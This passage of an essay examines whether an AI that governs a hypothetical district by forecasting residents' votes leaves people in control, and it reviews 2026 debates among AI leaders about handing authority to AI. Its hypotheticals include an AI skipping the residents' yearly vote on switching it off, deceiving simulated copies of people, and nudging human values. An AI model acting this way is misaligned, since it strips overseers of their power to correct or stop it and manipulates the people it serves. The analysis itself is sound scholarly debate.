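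Unlike dogs, though, people have opinions about being governed, including about being governed by an AI. An AI that forecast all their choices would forecast those opinions too. If most residents would choose to go back to voting, the AI would have to hand back control of the district.

### Awake, and able to overrule

If the residents can cancel projects, it matters whether they are awake. Suppose 3 of the year's 100 forecasts are wrong. The residents can cancel those three projects only if they are awake and attentive. If the forecasts were perfect, there would be nothing to cancel, and the residents would be in the lifeguard's position.

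They can do this only if they understand what is happening. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5, 10 or 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People in that position might have a switch but not know when to use it. On the platform that Low and colleagues studied, even people who could understand their AI representative's work seldom corrected it.

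The AI could also forecast whether people would overrule it. Each January the residents can vote to switch it off. Suppose it forecasts that 900 of the 1,000 would keep it, and skips the vote to save them ten minutes. The forecast may well be correct, but the AI can skip the vote every January for the same reason, and without a vote nobody will find out when its forecast is wrong. The residents lose one decision if the AI uses a forecast to decide the future of the car park, but they may lose the means to reverse any decision if it also uses one to decide whether to keep relying on forecasts. The word "permanently" in Bostrom's and Ord's definitions therefore applies much more readily to a district without its January vote.

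If the AI instead predicted that the sleeping people would vote to switch it off, that prediction would also be of limited use to them. The AI could shut down, but nobody would be awake to take over.

### Models that are people

To predict the plumber perfectly, the AI might need an extremely detailed model of him. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, ask whether AI systems that predicted people with perfect accuracy would contain copies of them. Nobody knows how much detail that would take or whether such a copy would be conscious. But if the copies are people, then somebody is thinking about the square again, even while everyone else in the district is asleep. The plumber's copy considers his van and the cheese and then decides, which seems to be a real choice.

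It is less clear whether a human is choosing. Bostrom's definition is about intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include simulated people and perhaps the AI. By that standard, a world that simulated people ran for themselves might not be a catastrophe. Ord's definition is about humanity, so we still have to decide whether that includes someone with a human mind and memories but no human body.

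The copy's choice may also not be the plumber's. If the plumber is awake, he and his copy are two people who agree about the square. Similarly, if one identical twin fills in the other's ballot, the other hasn't voted, even if he would have marked the same box. If the plumber has died, the copy has a better claim to act for him, as his closest successor, though the copy is deciding about a car park he will never use.

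The copy's own beliefs are a further problem. He will give the plumber's answer only if he falsely believes that he is the plumber, standing in a real polling booth and deciding about his own street. If the AI told him the truth, he would have other concerns, such as what happens to him after the count, and he might trade his vote on the square for another hour of running time. The AI can therefore deceive the copy and get an accurate forecast, or tell him the truth and get an honest vote from someone who no longer votes as the plumber would.

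Neither kind of copy would run the district, because the AI decides when to start the copies, what to ask them and what to do with their answers. If it made a new copy for each forecast, it would create and end 100,000 a year. Jurors have more power over a trial than these copies have over the district, since jurors can talk to each other, send the judge a note and complain after the trial.

### The case that people keep their influence

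Suppose a woman leaves her house to a donkey sanctuary. When she dies, the sanctuary gets the house because she wanted it to, and if she had preferred a lifeboat charity, the charity would have got it instead. She can't intervene after her death, just as the sleeping residents can't, but it would be strange to say that her solicitor decided who got the house. Someone who thinks that people keep their influence can say the same about the AI, because it carries out what people want and would have produced a different world if humanity had a different character.

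Being predictable also doesn't seem to take anything away from people. *Agency engineering* cites Thomas Aquinas, who asked nearly 800 years ago whether people can be free if God knows everything they will do, and essentially answered yes. One reader of the essay adds that perfect prediction is possible only in a deterministic universe, so any threat to free will would come from determinism, which was there before anyone made a prediction.

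But the essay attributes Aquinas's answer mostly to his assumption that God wasn't interested in interfering. The AI in the district does interfere, because it predicts how the plumber would vote and sends in the builders before he can vote.

The comparison with wills is also weak because the woman signed hers. When someone dies without a will, the law divides the property among close relatives, partly because most people would have wanted that. The result may be what the dead person would have chosen, but nobody says they chose it. Even signed wills have limits. English law, for example, restricts how long the dead can tie up property, so that living people can use it in ways the dead didn't foresee.

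Mitelut and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty for this position, which assumes that people's character determines what the AI does. The AI may also determine their character. Researchers often define a safe AI as one that does what people intend. Mitelut and colleagues argue that such systems tend to deplete human agency, meaning people's power to control their present and future social, political and economic goals. An AI designed to satisfy people's wishes can give them what they want or change what they want, and changing it is sometimes easier. The AI can do this without seeking power or malfunctioning. Mitelut and colleagues expect agency loss to become the simplest solution to the problem designers have given the AI.

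Mitelut and colleagues picture this as a gradual narrowing of choice. An AI helps someone decide by removing options she is unlikely to pick, so she later chooses from a shorter list. She may still feel in control. They cite research in psychology and neuroscience showing that people's sense of controlling an event does not always match whether they actually control it.

In their simulations, AI systems that could affect people's values changed them drastically, even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose friends, news and weather together push a resident's liking for street markets up or down by two points each week, at random. These pushes mostly cancel out, and after four years they typically leave her about 29 points from where she started. If the AI pushes by only 0.2 points a week, but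 always in the same direction, it moves her about 42 points in the same time. Its forecasts would still follow her character, but its own nudges would account for much of her liking for markets.

*Agency engineering* argues that even a truly aligned AI would change what people want if it changed society, whether or not anyone meant it to, because people's aims have always come largely from the society around them. Nobody has a reliable way to separate manipulation from ordinary cultural change or from a good argument, so it is hard to know what designers should forbid. The complaint that AI would change people's wishes is also weaker because those wishes were never independent of advertisers, priests and parents. AI could still be more dangerous than any of these if a few systems advised everyone and pushed in the same direction.

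Mitelut and colleagues want designers to make preserving agency a separate goal, with its own penalty for reducing people's future choices. They reject the view that asking an AI to do something useful, such as curing cancer, already implies this goal. But they also argue that AI systems will increasingly have to judge which actions preserve agency, because people won't be able to foresee the effects. Protecting human agency would then depend on predictions too. In the district, the AI would forecast whether skipping the January vote would leave the residents with fewer choices later, and the residents would have to trust its answer.

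### The case that models have replaced them

The sleeping district is the best evidence for the view that models have taken over. Decisions continue when the residents are gone but would stop if the models were gone. It seems to follow that the models are in control and people are not, even if the models were originally based on them.

Mitelut and colleagues ask whether people would still be the true causes of their actions if a machine had pre-empted most of those actions. They imagine a test, similar to the Turing test, in which an AI that predicts a person's future choices above some level of accuracy, such as 30%, could count as having pre-empted that person's agency. That figure is far too low, since the twins in Park and colleagues' first study matched 69% of people's survey answers and pre-empted nobody. Any threshold based on accuracy alone has the same problem. A man who always drinks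 tea in the morning is almost perfectly predictable, but he still makes the tea himself, and an AI would pre-empt him only if it made the tea first.

The argument from the sleeping district has a more general weakness, which is that people can be dispensable for a while and still be in control. An autopilot keeps a ship on course while the captain is asleep, and the ship would drift without it. The captain is then as dispensable as the residents, but she is still in command because she set the course and can wake up and change it.

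A defender of the argument can reply that an ordinary autopilot needs the captain as soon as something unexpected happens. If it could respond to every iceberg exactly as she would, she would never need to wake up. She would still have some command, but only because she could wake up and take the wheel. A captain drugged by her crew would have none, however well the ship was sailing. So the same models could leave residents in command if their district had a working switch, but replace them if it didn't.

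### The case that influence becomes hollow

An AI system could follow people's wishes closely for years with nothing to ensure that it kept doing so. On this view, people's influence is hollow because it lasts only as long as the system keeps consulting its models of them, and they could do nothing if it stopped. The subject of Pettit's kindly master gets their way only because the master allows it, and people would depend on the system in the same way.

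Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the system stops following its models of people, perhaps because of a bad update or a new operator, and that nobody can restore it. The chance that it is still following them is then

after 100 years: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

after 500 years: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If the system stopped following people's wishes and they had a 50% chance each year of making it follow them again, it would follow their wishes in about 98% of years over the long run. Its forecasts could be equally good whether or not people had this ability.

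People have usually had more security than this because, as *Gradual Disempowerment* points out, states and economies could not run without them. Taxpayers, clerks and soldiers can stop cooperating. A council that ignored a vote used to risk a strike by its bin collectors. In the district, forecasts replace the votes and machines empty the bins, so residents have no work to withhold if the AI ignores its forecasts of their votes. The paper adds that losing influence in one area makes losses in another harder to repair. For instance, people who no longer matter to the economy have less to bargain with in politics.

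One reply is that human influence has always depended on someone's cooperation. An election works only if officials count honestly and the army accepts the result, so if depending on cooperation makes influence hollow, voters' influence has always been hollow. This is fair, but officials and soldiers are also citizens who have to live with the result. Thousands of them would have to agree to ignore it, whereas a single change to an AI that ran everything could have the same effect overnight.

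Designers might also try to build an AI that could never stop consulting its models. If they succeeded, the 1% would fall to zero and the kindly master could not act on a whim. People's wishes would then be secure, but people could not reform the arrangement on their own. If the residents later wanted to hold real votes, or to consult their neighbours' children instead of a model of their own younger selves, they would need the AI to predict this and act on it.

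### What AI leaders said in November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. They mostly discussed whether an AI with better judgment than people should decide for them, and said less about predicting human choices.

According to Mills, some employees of Anthropic had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. They reasoned that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, it is irrational or even unethical to refuse. Mills also quoted remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. The remark closest to acting on predicted choices came from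 Amodei's 2024 essay, which described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values.

Rival executives objected to any general transfer of power, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball had already criticised what he called the industry's silent consensus that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people share this expectation because it seems inevitable, and they don't necessarily think it is good.

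*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a similar mood among people who build AI in San Francisco. One told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Teslo also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She asks how anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

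Amodei replied to Mills the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its original report.

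He also distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from start to finish. His examples of such tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, where he thinks more autonomy is often desirable and will save many lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

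Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the original report's framing uncharitable at best, since people already give AI some power to decide whenever they use a coding agent. He finds Amodei's reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. But he doubts that any company has a workable alternative to an eventual handover. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

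Amodei's distinction is useful, but it would be hard to apply to the district. Building a market square, closing a chip van and handing out allotments are all tasks. An AI that completed each of them based on a forecast would never have to ask for the power to govern, yet after 100 such tasks it would have settled everything on the district's list for the year. The distinction works better if people decide which tasks the AI gets and can take them back. A programmer whose agent writes a whole application by itself can still delete the application. An AI that drove every car in the country would also be completing tasks, but if it set the speed limits by forecasting how people would vote on them, it would have begun to govern, and its passengers might not notice.
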